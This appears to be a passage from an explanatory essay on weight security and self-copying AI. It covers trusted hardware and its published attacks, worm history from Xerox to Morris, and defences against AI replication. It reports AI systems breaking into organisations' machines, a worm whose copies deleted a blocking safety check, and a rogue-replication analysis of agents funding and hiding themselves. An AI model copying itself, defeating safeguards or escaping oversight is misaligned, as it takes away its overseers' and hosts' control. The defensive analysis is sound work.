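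Speed is still the main obstacle. In 2024, Jungho Moon and colleagues reported that their system, THOR, took about ten minutes on one GPU to process a short text with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million parameters. Without encryption, this takes a fraction of a second. By early 2026, Cachemir could produce a token from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in a little under 100 seconds on a GPU. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take about 14 hours. Zhou and Freeman's fifteen television boxes could generate a reply that long in 21 minutes with a larger model.

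These systems also leave a developer's weights open to theft. They encrypt the customer's prompt so that the company running the model can't read it, but the weights stay readable on that company's machines. Protecting the weights would require encrypting them too, which would take more memory and make each multiplication slower.

Every answer would then come out encrypted, and reading it would require a key. The company would need to keep that key off the machine that holds the weights, since an intruder could otherwise steal both. A thief who copied only the encrypted weights could run the model but could not read its answers. This protection would be strong and would need no special hardware, but at present speeds nobody could run a popular service this way.

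### What a thief can do with stolen weights

A thief's computer is a malicious host for stolen weights. Methods for detecting attacks on mobile agents barely help the developer, because they rely on the agent or its results returning for inspection. Stolen weights don't come back, and copying them leaves no mark on them.

Encrypting stored weights protects them from a thief who takes only the encrypted file. But the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model at normal speed, so an intruder on the right server can read them while they are in use. Software can make readable weights harder to obtain, but once a thief has them, the developer has no practical way to stop the thief from running the model.

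Even perfect obfuscation would not change this. It would hide how the model works, which might prevent a competitor from studying its design or a criminal from retraining it. But a virtual black box still answers every input, and the thief usually wants a working model. The thief could still run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

An expiry date would not stop a stolen model from running either. Hohl's agents could carry money that expired because a bank would refuse it after a set date. A stolen model can run without anyone else accepting it, and the thief controls the computer's clock.

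Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training is part of the weights, so a stolen copy does keep it, but the thief can reverse it with more training. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, while keeping the model's general abilities.

The best software protection is to withhold something the program needs. In Algesheimer and colleagues' design, the host could not finish a run without the online service. An AI company that sells access to a model goes further by keeping all the weights on its own servers, where customers' computers can't read them. This protects the weights very well from customers, but not from someone who breaks into the servers and takes the complete file.

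Hardware still limits who can run a stolen model. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or at least seven if it were compressed to a quarter of that size. That is too expensive for most individuals, but a company, a large criminal group or a government could afford it.

### What a machine's owner can do to an AI system

When a self-copying AI system runs on somebody else's machine, the machine's owner can read, change, copy or stop it, for the same reasons that a shop could do this to the flower agent. Those reasons depend only on who controls the machine, so they apply to more capable programs too.

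An AI agent is in one respect easier to inspect than the mobile agents of the 1990s, because its state is mostly text. Its notes and saved conversation may record in ordinary language what it has been doing. OpenAI worked out which test tasks its agents had discussed by reading their messages. An agent's files may also contain logins it has used or addresses of other machines it has reached, so one captured copy could help investigators find others.

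Model weights are much harder to interpret, but the owner can delete them without understanding them. If the copy uses an unmodified public model, an investigator can identify the model by comparing its file hashes with those the developer published. An investigator can also save the whole system and run it repeatedly in a closed sandbox, giving it different inputs to see what it does. Algesheimer and colleagues wanted to stop malicious hosts from doing this same repeated testing.

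The owner's advantage is less clear if an intruder gains administrator control, because the owner's commands then pass through an operating system that the intruder also controls. But the owner still has the hardware, and can turn off the power, examine the disk from another computer and reinstall everything. On a rented machine, the cloud company controls the hypervisor beneath the customer's operating system and can stop the whole virtual machine.

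Not every owner can use all of these powers. A company may have staff who know how to examine a disk, but the owner of a cheap television box probably lacks the tools and knowledge to do so. That owner can still unplug the box. In the fifteen-box experiment, unplugging any one box would have stopped the model unless another machine could take over that box's part.

An AI system that copies only its harness, and not its weights, is exposed to a second host, the model's provider. The provider receives the model's input at each step, so it can examine the agent's activity even if the computer's owner has noticed nothing. A copy that runs its own weights avoids this, but everything it needs is then on machines that somebody else may inspect or unplug.

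These powers are useful only if somebody notices the program and acts, and at least two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not notice. A thief needs only one machine to benefit from stolen weights, but defenders may have to find nearly every machine that holds a copy. The Toronto researchers learned this when they missed a single copy of their worm.

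## Trusted hardware for model weights

Because software gave agents no general protection from their hosts, Yee proposed in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that each host contain a second, smaller computer that the host's owner could not control. This secure coprocessor has its own processor and memory in a package fitted with sensors. If the sensors detect an attempt to probe the inside, the device erases its memory, including any keys.

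As Yee explains in *Bennet's Research Summary*, each coprocessor has its own public key, which its manufacturer certifies. An agent's owner encrypts the agent's sensitive code with that key, so the host can pass the code to the coprocessor but can't read it. The owner then has to trust the coprocessor's manufacturer instead of whoever runs the host. IBM announced a commercial secure coprocessor, the 4758, in 1997, according to Yee's *Secure Coprocessors Research* (2004).

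In *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán (1998) explain why it is better to trust the hardware's manufacturer than the company running the host. They expected millions of hosts, many run by unknown companies, but only a few hundred makers of trusted hardware, few enough for experts to inspect. Each maker would have a reputation to protect, and would gain little from cheating because it would have no access to the data on machines it had sold.

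One example from mobile agent research is an agent that carries the details of several credit cards and should reveal only one to any one shop. A dishonest shop can't read the agent, but it could save the encrypted copy, let the agent pay, then start the saved copy and ask for a different card. To prevent this, the hardware needs a reliable clock and some permanent memory, so that an agent can expire and tell whether it has already run there.

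Wilhelm and his coauthors conceded that an owner with enough time and money might break into the hardware. They imagined a sealed computer under constant video surveillance, with surprise inspections. In 2003 Claessens and colleagues judged that trusted hardware avoided the malicious-host problem but cost too much for many uses.

### How a server releases the key

Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) now build a version of this protection, called a trusted execution environment, into ordinary server processors. It is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. For AI, this area is usually a whole virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a matching protected mode, which a developer needs because the GPU does most of the computation with the weights.

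Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company and an AI developer, sets out how to protect weights this way:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts only the encrypted file on the host. The key stays on a separate key server.
2. The host's processor starts a protected virtual machine and hashes the software it loads there. This hash is called a measurement.
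3. The software creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected environment.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the temporary public key. Sending this report to a distant party is called remote attestation. A GPU with a protected mode can sign a report of its own.
5. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, then compares the measurement with a list of software the developer has approved.
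6. If they match, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected environment can decrypt it.
7. The environment decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If an intruder changes the software so that it saves an extra copy of the weights, the measurement also changes, and the server does not release the key. This check happens before the intruder has anything that will run, whereas an intruder who steals a signed model can ignore the signature.

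The key server then becomes an obvious target. The simplest choice is a key service from the same cloud company that runs the model, but anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the service's rules and get the key. A developer can run its own key server instead, but this is harder to build well. The strictest option is to create the key inside a protected environment and never let it leave. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when the model needs to start.

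### Who uses it for weights

RAND strongly recommends trusted execution environments for weights at its two highest security levels, with three conditions. The environment must protect against physical attacks, the key must stay inside it, and auditors must have checked the code that runs there.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design for companies that want to run their models on other companies' machines. The model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds, and the machine's operator can run the service but cannot read the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar method that encrypts the whole software package containing the model.

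These documents describe how to build such a system, but not how many developers have built one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper sets out design principles and does not report that Anthropic runs Claude this way. Some existing services use the same hardware mainly to protect customers' privacy. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, the company's Model Vault Encrypted service is meant to prevent anyone involved in running it from reading a customer's prompts or the model's responses.

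Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid trusted hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they note that NVIDIA reports similarly small slowdowns for running models.

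Standard software not adjusted for the protected mode ran 30 to 40 per cent slower. The delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, because the calculations run at nearly full speed. Each command to the GPU must pass through an encrypted channel, which raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program sent them as one group, the step took only 4 per cent longer.

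### What stays unprotected

The protection depends partly on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the fast links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works because NVIDIA's system is proprietary and very complex, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out.

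*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code the processor loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the program that runs the model has a flaw, an attacker may be able to exploit it from outside and read the weights while the measurement still matches. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists such flaws among the threats its design does not cover, along with a dishonest administrator of the key server, physical attacks, and side channels, which are signals, such as timing, that reveal information about secret data.

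An intruder in the system that builds the software could insert malicious code before the developer approves the software, as happened at SolarWinds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that produces an identical file every time, so that several parties can build the software separately and compare results. They also warn developers to remove old versions from the approved list, because an attacker could otherwise start a version with a known flaw and still receive the key.

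The environment protects only the weights inside it. If the developer trains the model on unprotected machines or keeps an unencrypted backup, a thief can take that copy instead.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have published several ways to defeat these protections. Most use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most damaging attacks, which they first announced in October 2025. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. With it, they extracted the key that an up-to-date Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine. Anyone with that key can sign a false report for unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software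 on an unprotected machine.

For model weights, a forged report is worse than a leak from one machine. The key server in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design releases the key to anything that presents a valid report, so it might send the key to a thief who could forge one.

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report that it takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about fifteen. Either is short enough that a technician with a reason to be in the room could carry out the attack.

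The attack works because the processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address identically every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect far too little memory for a large model.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a related weakness. A device drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypts correctly. Wilhelm and colleagues' dishonest shop used the same kind of trick when it restarted an old copy of an agent. DDRop affects protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel's TDX it can also forge attestation reports.

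Two other attacks from 2026 need no device. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their reports. *SKYFALL* describes how highly privileged software can recover data from inside AMD processors. These attacks matter more for remote theft, because an intruder may take over a host's software without coming near the building.

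| Attack | Published | Main result | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Exposed protected data on older Intel and AMD servers | Physical | About $50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | Extracted an attestation key from an older Intel server | Physical and operating system | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD servers and forged Intel reports | Physical and operating system | Under $1,000 |
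| DDRop | September 2026 | Interfered with protected machines on Intel and AMD and forged Intel reports | Physical and server software | Low-cost device |
| Mior | September 2026 | Read and changed protected memory on AMD and forged reports | Hypervisor | None |
| SKYFALL | November 2026 | Read protected data on AMD | Privileged software | None |

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. AMD did assign SKYFALL an official vulnerability number.

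RAND recommends an environment that resists physical attacks, but the manufacturers say their products are not designed to do so. A developer therefore has to protect the hardware with guards, locks and cameras, much as Wilhelm and colleagues imagined.

### Proving who manages the machine

The main response has been to check who looks after a machine as well as what software it runs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a thorough hardware fix and proposes a register of trusted machines. Every processor has a unique number, and an organisation that guards its data centres well signs a certificate for each of its processors. The key server releases the key only if the number in the attestation report matches one of these certificates.

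This extra check would stop somebody who extracts a key from a server at home, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's number, which is not on the trusted organisation's list. The check takes only a few milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

The register does not help if the attacker works inside the trusted organisation. It also brings back some of the trust that the hardware was meant to remove, since a developer who doesn't want to rely on a cloud company's software still has to rely on its guards and technicians. That may be reasonable for a large cloud company, which has a reputation to lose. Such trust is a much weaker basis for installing a confidential model on a customer's own premises, another use that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, because the customer can spend as long as it likes alone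 with the machine.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports another problem, in a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client could check a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

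### A model inside the protected environment

Trusted hardware works best against a thief who copies stored files. The encrypted weights are useless without the key, although the thief could keep them, hoping to steal the key or break the encryption later. The hardware also makes theft harder for an intruder who controls the host, because the intruder would need an attack like Mior or a flaw in the approved software.

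Trusted hardware does much less to stop a model from copying itself than to stop outsiders from stealing its weights, because the model already runs inside the protected environment. The processor keeps outsiders from reading the protected memory, but it does not restrict what the software inside does with it. If a harness in the same environment let the model run commands with access to that memory, the model could read its own weights. The attestation report would still be valid, because it describes the software that the processor loaded, not the commands the model gave afterwards.

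Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design reduces this danger by keeping the protected program simple. The program loads the model, passes it prompts and returns its answers through one fixed connection. An agent's commands should run in a separate sandbox that never holds the weights. An egress limit can also cap what leaves the protected environment. The hardware makes both measures more reliable because an intruder can't quietly replace the approved program with one that ignores them.

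A developer also has to consider what its AI agents are permitted to do outside the environment. An agent with permission to change the key server's rules, or to approve new software, poses the same risk as an employee with that permission. The hardware would carry out the agent's instructions as usual, so the agent would not need to defeat it. Requiring a person to approve such changes would help, provided the agent can't give the approval itself.

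The protection can also make it harder for a cloud company to find out what a customer is running. The company can normally inspect a virtual machine's memory, but not if the customer has rented a protected machine. It can still see the network traffic and the bill, and turn the machine off.

### Chips that report their location

Some proposals would use security features in chips to control who can run powerful AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

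One way to find a smuggled chip is to send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If a signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The method relies on the chip keeping its signing key secret, and TEE.fail shows that this is hard to guarantee when an attacker has the chip.

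The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use some method of checking where their chips are. Timed signals are one option, and others include inspections and statements from the companies themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. By mid-November it was not yet law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

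The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, opposes the bill and has called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

Others think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits he or she has no legal experience, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a company could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait for the rules to take effect. The first objection is stronger, though it would matter less if the government chose timed signals instead of inspections.

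In 2024 James Petrie described a more ambitious proposal called "offline licensing", in which a chip runs only while it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had gone missing. The Chip Security Act's tracking options would check a chip's location but would not stop it from running. NVIDIA opposes the idea of offline licensing. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments, because anyone who gained control of it could turn off chips that hospitals or businesses depend on.

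Neither kind of control alone would do much against stolen weights. A thief could run a stolen model on chips that are where their owner said they would be, or rent approved chips from another country. A regulator could use licensing to stop those chips, but only after learning which ones were running the model. Small models can also run on cheap household devices, which a law about advanced AI chips would not cover.

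## Hosts that never agreed to run the program

Mobile agents could run only on computers whose operators had installed the right software and chosen to admit them, and few operators did. Computer worms spread without the operator's consent, through software flaws and stolen logins. A self-copying AI system could spread either way, on rented machines or hacked ones.

### Why few hosts admitted mobile agents

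In *Mobile Agents* (2004), Vigna gives ten reasons why mobile agents failed, based largely on his experience of building and testing them. Several explain why a host would refuse to run an agent. Every machine that an agent might visit needed software to receive it, and researchers had already found security holes in the existing versions. It was also unclear whether a host should check the identity of the agent's developer, whoever signed its code, the user who sent it or the host it had just left. Vigna thought that any rule combining these would be so complicated that administrators would make mistakes. Mobile agents also worked much like worms, so a network of hosts that accepted travelling programs would help harmful ones to spread too.

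Hosts and users rarely gained enough to justify these risks. Carzaniga and colleagues point out that an agent could even increase network traffic, because it carries its results from site to site. Suppose an agent searches ten sites and collects 100 kilobytes at each. It leaves the first site with 100 kilobytes, the second with 200 and the last with 1,000, for a total of 5,500 kilobytes transferred. If the user's computer sends a small search program to each site instead, the ten sites return only 1,000 kilobytes in total. Agents did better when they could discard most of what they read. For example, an agent looking for the busiest connection in a company's network carries little more than one number. Carzaniga and colleagues found that such cases were rare, and that none had led to a widely used application.

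Simpler kinds of mobile code succeeded instead, above all the JavaScript programs that browsers download with web pages. The machine that runs the code requests it, and the code stays on that machine.

Carzaniga and colleagues consider security arguably the main reason that mobile agents failed. A server that runs visitors' code has to anticipate anything the code might do, whereas one that answers a fixed set of requests has to guard only against bad requests. But *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) summarises a September 2000 discussion whose participants thought that many uses of agents did not raise this problem, because one organisation often owned all the machines and agents. They gave more weight to the fact that agent systems forced developers to rebuild their applications around a large, unfamiliar package.

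Both explanations are plausible. Security was manageable inside one company, but ordinary software was usually good enough there. An agent that could compare many companies' products might have been more useful, but the sellers had little reason to let it run on their servers. The field's main conference met for the last time in 2002, after the number and quality of submissions had fallen.

### The worms at Xerox

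Programs that copied themselves between machines existed before mobile agents. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and John Shoch and Jon Hupp built such programs there to use the computers that stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm as a program made up of several "segments", each running on a different machine. Every segment had a record of how many there should be, and if one disappeared, the others found a replacement.

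A segment looked for a free machine by trying one network address after another. An idle Alto normally ran a memory test, which replied that the machine was available. The segment then sent a request for the machine to restart and load a copy of the worm. Nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart, so the machine's own software had to accept the request. Users also had to trust the programmers, and Shoch and Hupp reassured them by leaving out any code that could write to a disk. In needing the cooperation of both the machines and their users, the PARC worms were closer to mobile agents than to later worms.

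The worms did useful work. One displayed a cartoon on screens around the building each morning, another telephoned people to wake them up, and a third tested the network using as many as 120 machines.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and came back to find that dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm took over the machine and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted and could load onto a new machine but not run there. Each new segment failed immediately, so the worm never reached its full size and kept looking for more machines. Nobody knew where the surviving segments were, and some of the available machines were in locked rooms.

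The researchers had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate program to send a stop command across the network to every segment. The worm stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building.

A worm could also grow when a fault split the network in two. If a two-segment worm had one segment on each side, each segment would treat the other as dead and find a new partner, so one worm became two. Shoch and Hupp later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could restrict or shut down a worm that grew too large. After the early tests, their worms ran without trouble, one for more than a month.

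The stop message worked because every segment could still receive it and shut down. If the corruption had damaged that part of the program, the researchers would have had to go from room to room to stop the worm. Developers have even less reason to rely on a built-in stop message for AI systems, since copies of the Toronto worm deleted a safety check that was blocking them. The worm watcher is a better model, at least for detection, because it could spot unusual growth without relying on the worm's own code.

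### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that broke into machines and ran on them without permission. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, describes how it spread. The worm affected two makes of computer that ran versions of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley. It exploited flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used a feature that let users move between trusted machines without a password. It infected the same machines repeatedly, until the extra copies overloaded them.

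Press reports said the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. This figure came from applying an estimated 10 per cent infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

According to Purdue University's *Do You Know What the Morris Worm Is?*, Morris tried to help stop the worm by emailing a friend at Harvard instructions for destroying it, but the worm had slowed the network so much that the message arrived too late.

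System administrators ended the outbreak by closing the security holes that let the worm in. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), reports that researchers at Berkeley published temporary measures by 5 a.m. the next day, less than twelve hours after the worm's discovery. By about 9 p.m., they had published fixes for all the flaws the worm used, and researchers at Purdue University had found another simple way to stop it. Most sites were free of the worm by the evening of 4 November. A court later convicted Morris under a 1986 law against computer crime.

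Many sites had disconnected from the Internet to protect themselves, which made it harder to receive the repairs. No organisation was in charge of the response. Hoy and colleagues report that people did not know whom to tell about the worm, and that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no Unix expert to judge it. More than a month later, several manufacturers reportedly still had not supplied repairs for two of the flaws. After the outbreak, government agencies and other groups set up computer emergency response centres, partly to avoid such confusion.

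Repairs like Berkeley's would probably only slow an AI-driven worm, which could look for another way in. But defenders would still need to get instructions to thousands of separate owners, over a network that may be failing.

### What machine owners can do

Owners would have more time to respond to an AI-driven worm like the one in Toronto than they had in 1988. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its test network because it needed hundreds of responses from its model for each target. Guan and colleagues expect this delay to shrink as models and hardware get faster. They recommend that companies use AI tools to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and automate patch testing so they can install patches sooner.

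The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, also tells organisations to patch every day. daily.dev's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* summarises guidance from Anthropic, which recommends giving priority to flaws that attackers are already exploiting or are likely to exploit soon. Anthropic also tells companies to prepare for about ten times as many flaw reports. An organisation that already struggles to install patches will need to change how it works, because more effort alone won't be enough to handle that increase.

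Patching does not fix weak passwords or files that the wrong people can change, and the Toronto worm exploited both. Owners therefore also need to limit what an intruder can reach from a captured machine. Each of the 33 machines in the Toronto network could contact all the others, which makes 528 possible pairs. Splitting the network into eleven separate groups of three would have left only 33 pairs, and a copy on any machine could have attacked at most two others.

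Engineers call this micro-segmentation. Real companies can't apply it so strictly, because staff in every department need shared services such as email and file storage. A worm that captures a shared server may be able to reach every group that uses it. Guan and colleagues therefore also recommend "zero trust", in which every request needs fresh authentication and authorisation, even one from inside the company's network. The trusted logins that the Morris worm used had no such check.

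Anthropic's guidance also says employees should log in with keys locked inside a piece of hardware. An agent can't copy such a key to another machine, as it could a password or a login file, because the key never leaves its chip. It could still use the key from the original machine, perhaps on behalf of copies elsewhere, but disconnecting that machine would cut off all of them. According to Saltdata, another summary of the guidance, programs should also prove their identity to each other cryptographically, and logins should expire quickly.

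Monitoring would have caught the Toronto worm fairly easily. Its copies sent regular messages through unusual network ports, installed their own login keys and tried the same passwords on machine after machine. But the worm made no attempt to hide, and Guan and colleagues warn that a worm with administrator control could erase such traces.

Few households will do any of this for a television box. The manufacturer can better protect it, for example by turning off remote access before sale, which protects even buyers who never open the settings. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to buy only from reputable suppliers with a record of taking security seriously, but an unbranded box comes with no such record.

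### Companies that rent out computers

A cloud company can refuse a customer before any copy starts running. The usual proposal is a "know your customer" check, like those banks use, in which the company confirms who is opening an account.

The US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run identification programmes, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule targeted foreign customers who might use American computers for cyberattacks or to train large AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two presidential orders behind it, but the other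 remained.

Export controls do not fill this gap. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited access to advanced chips worldwide. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that, once the rule was formally rescinded, no American export control would restrict renting out cloud computing as such. According to Kharon, the department also warned that a cloud company may need a licence to serve an AI developer headquartered in China if the company knows that the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes further guidance from 31 May 2026 on licences for exporting chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. None of these measures would require a cloud company to check who is renting an ordinary server.

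Companies therefore largely set their own policies on checks, and there is little public evidence of how thoroughly they carry them out. The best evidence that checks can slow a model down comes from RepliBench, where models had trouble passing them, but those tests date from early 2025 and models have improved greatly since.

Even a strict check on new accounts would not stop an agent that already has access to one. Suppose a customer lets an AI agent manage her cloud account and tells it to set up a second copy of itself. The agent rents a server, installs the harness and copies its files. If it did this without her permission, the cloud company would still see the same identified customer renting the same server. A stolen account would cause the same problem. The American proposal also did not cover domestic customers.

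Customer checks are more practical for expensive machines than for cheap ones. A company that rents out large numbers of GPUs can afford to investigate each customer. A server that runs only a harness may cost a few dollars a month, or nothing under a free trial, so a careful check could cost the provider more than it earns from the sale.

### Model providers

Harness-only copying depends on the model's provider, so the most direct way to stop a copy is for the provider to cancel the copy's account. This works even if the harness is on a hacked server in a country whose authorities ignore complaints, because the provider does not need to know where the harness is running.

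Recognising a copy is harder than cutting it off. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, stores what is distinctive about each agent in text files of roughly 50 kilobytes. If copies send this text to the model with their requests, a provider that has identified one copy could search for the same instructions in requests from other accounts. But honest customers also run agents unattended all night, and some deliberately run several copies, so the provider has to judge what an agent is doing, such as running a scam or attacking other machines. An agent could make detection harder by rewriting its files or dividing suspicious work among several accounts.

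A copy that loses one account may find another by using a stolen login or switching to a different provider. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any model logins it found on captured machines, but they note that a future worm could use them to become more capable. Using those logins would also bring the worm to the attention of a company that could cut it off, so an attacker would have to choose between a stronger model and greater independence.

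No provider can cut off a copy that has switched to an open-weight model on a captured machine. The switch might make the copy less capable, since a harness that works well with a leading model may fail with a smaller one. This will matter less as small models improve.

Partial enforcement could also make later copies harder to find. Suppose copies edit their own instructions and gradually come to differ, and a provider detects half of them. The other half keep copying themselves, along with any changes that helped them avoid detection. After many rounds, most copies may be hard to detect, even if none of them planned it. This effect is inferred from evolution and has not been observed, but the possibility gives providers a reason to act while copies are few and similar.

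Cutting off a copy's money can also help. A bank can cancel a payment card quickly, but cryptocurrency is harder to block because no single company controls the account.

### Sites that distribute open weights

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model or require people to identify themselves before they download it. Either measure would disrupt a system whose new copies download public weights on arrival. Existing copies would then have to send the weights to new machines, which could be slow and would make the captured machines easier to notice.

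Taking a model down from a website doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. In March 2023, someone put the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but people kept sharing them. A widely used public model would be much harder to withdraw, because many thousands of people and companies may have their own copies. A site can compare hashes to block exact copies of a file it has removed, but this misses compressed versions, which have different hashes.

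Removal is therefore most useful soon after release, if the developer discovers a serious danger before many people have the model. Later, it would mainly inconvenience new users who obey the rules. An AI system that had already spread could keep using its existing copies of the weights.

### Removing a scattered population

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, obtain computers and multiply. They found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale once agents were capable enough. Agents that took 5 per cent of the income from one common kind of email fraud could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The researchers thought basic identity checks would probably not stop such agents, which could set up shell companies or buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. After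 consulting experts, they concluded that agents that competently used existing anonymity methods could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities.

The argument depends on agents taking income from experienced criminals, spending it without attracting attention, and avoiding mistakes across thousands of machines, all of which are difficult. The agents would also remain small compared with their opponents. At $1.50 an hour, $100 million would rent about 7,600 GPUs for a year. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, so the agents would have at most about one in every 2,000. Companies and governments would control nearly all the rest and would probably guard new chips more carefully after an outbreak, so the agents might survive but fall steadily further behind.

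Self-copying AI systems would be easier to contain if there were few of them, but also easier to overlook. The history of malicious software suggests that removing every copy is very difficult. Vigna noted in 2004 that some old worms had never disappeared and had become part of the Internet's "background noise". In January 2021, authorities in eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of hijacked computers, but it was spreading again before the end of the year. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, whereas a capable AI system might not need them.

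If defenders removed 99 per cent of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 doubled every 38 hours, roughly the average rate in the Toronto experiment, there would be 10,000 again in less than 11 days. Growth should be slower the second time, because owners will have repaired some of the flaws. Defenders must keep each copy from producing more than one successor on average, perhaps for years, but they don't need to find every copy at once.

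*AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes governments in a similar position. They could remove every copy only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they target the most harmful copies first and build systems to monitor computing power. This order of priorities is sensible, though the story is not evidence that this would happen.

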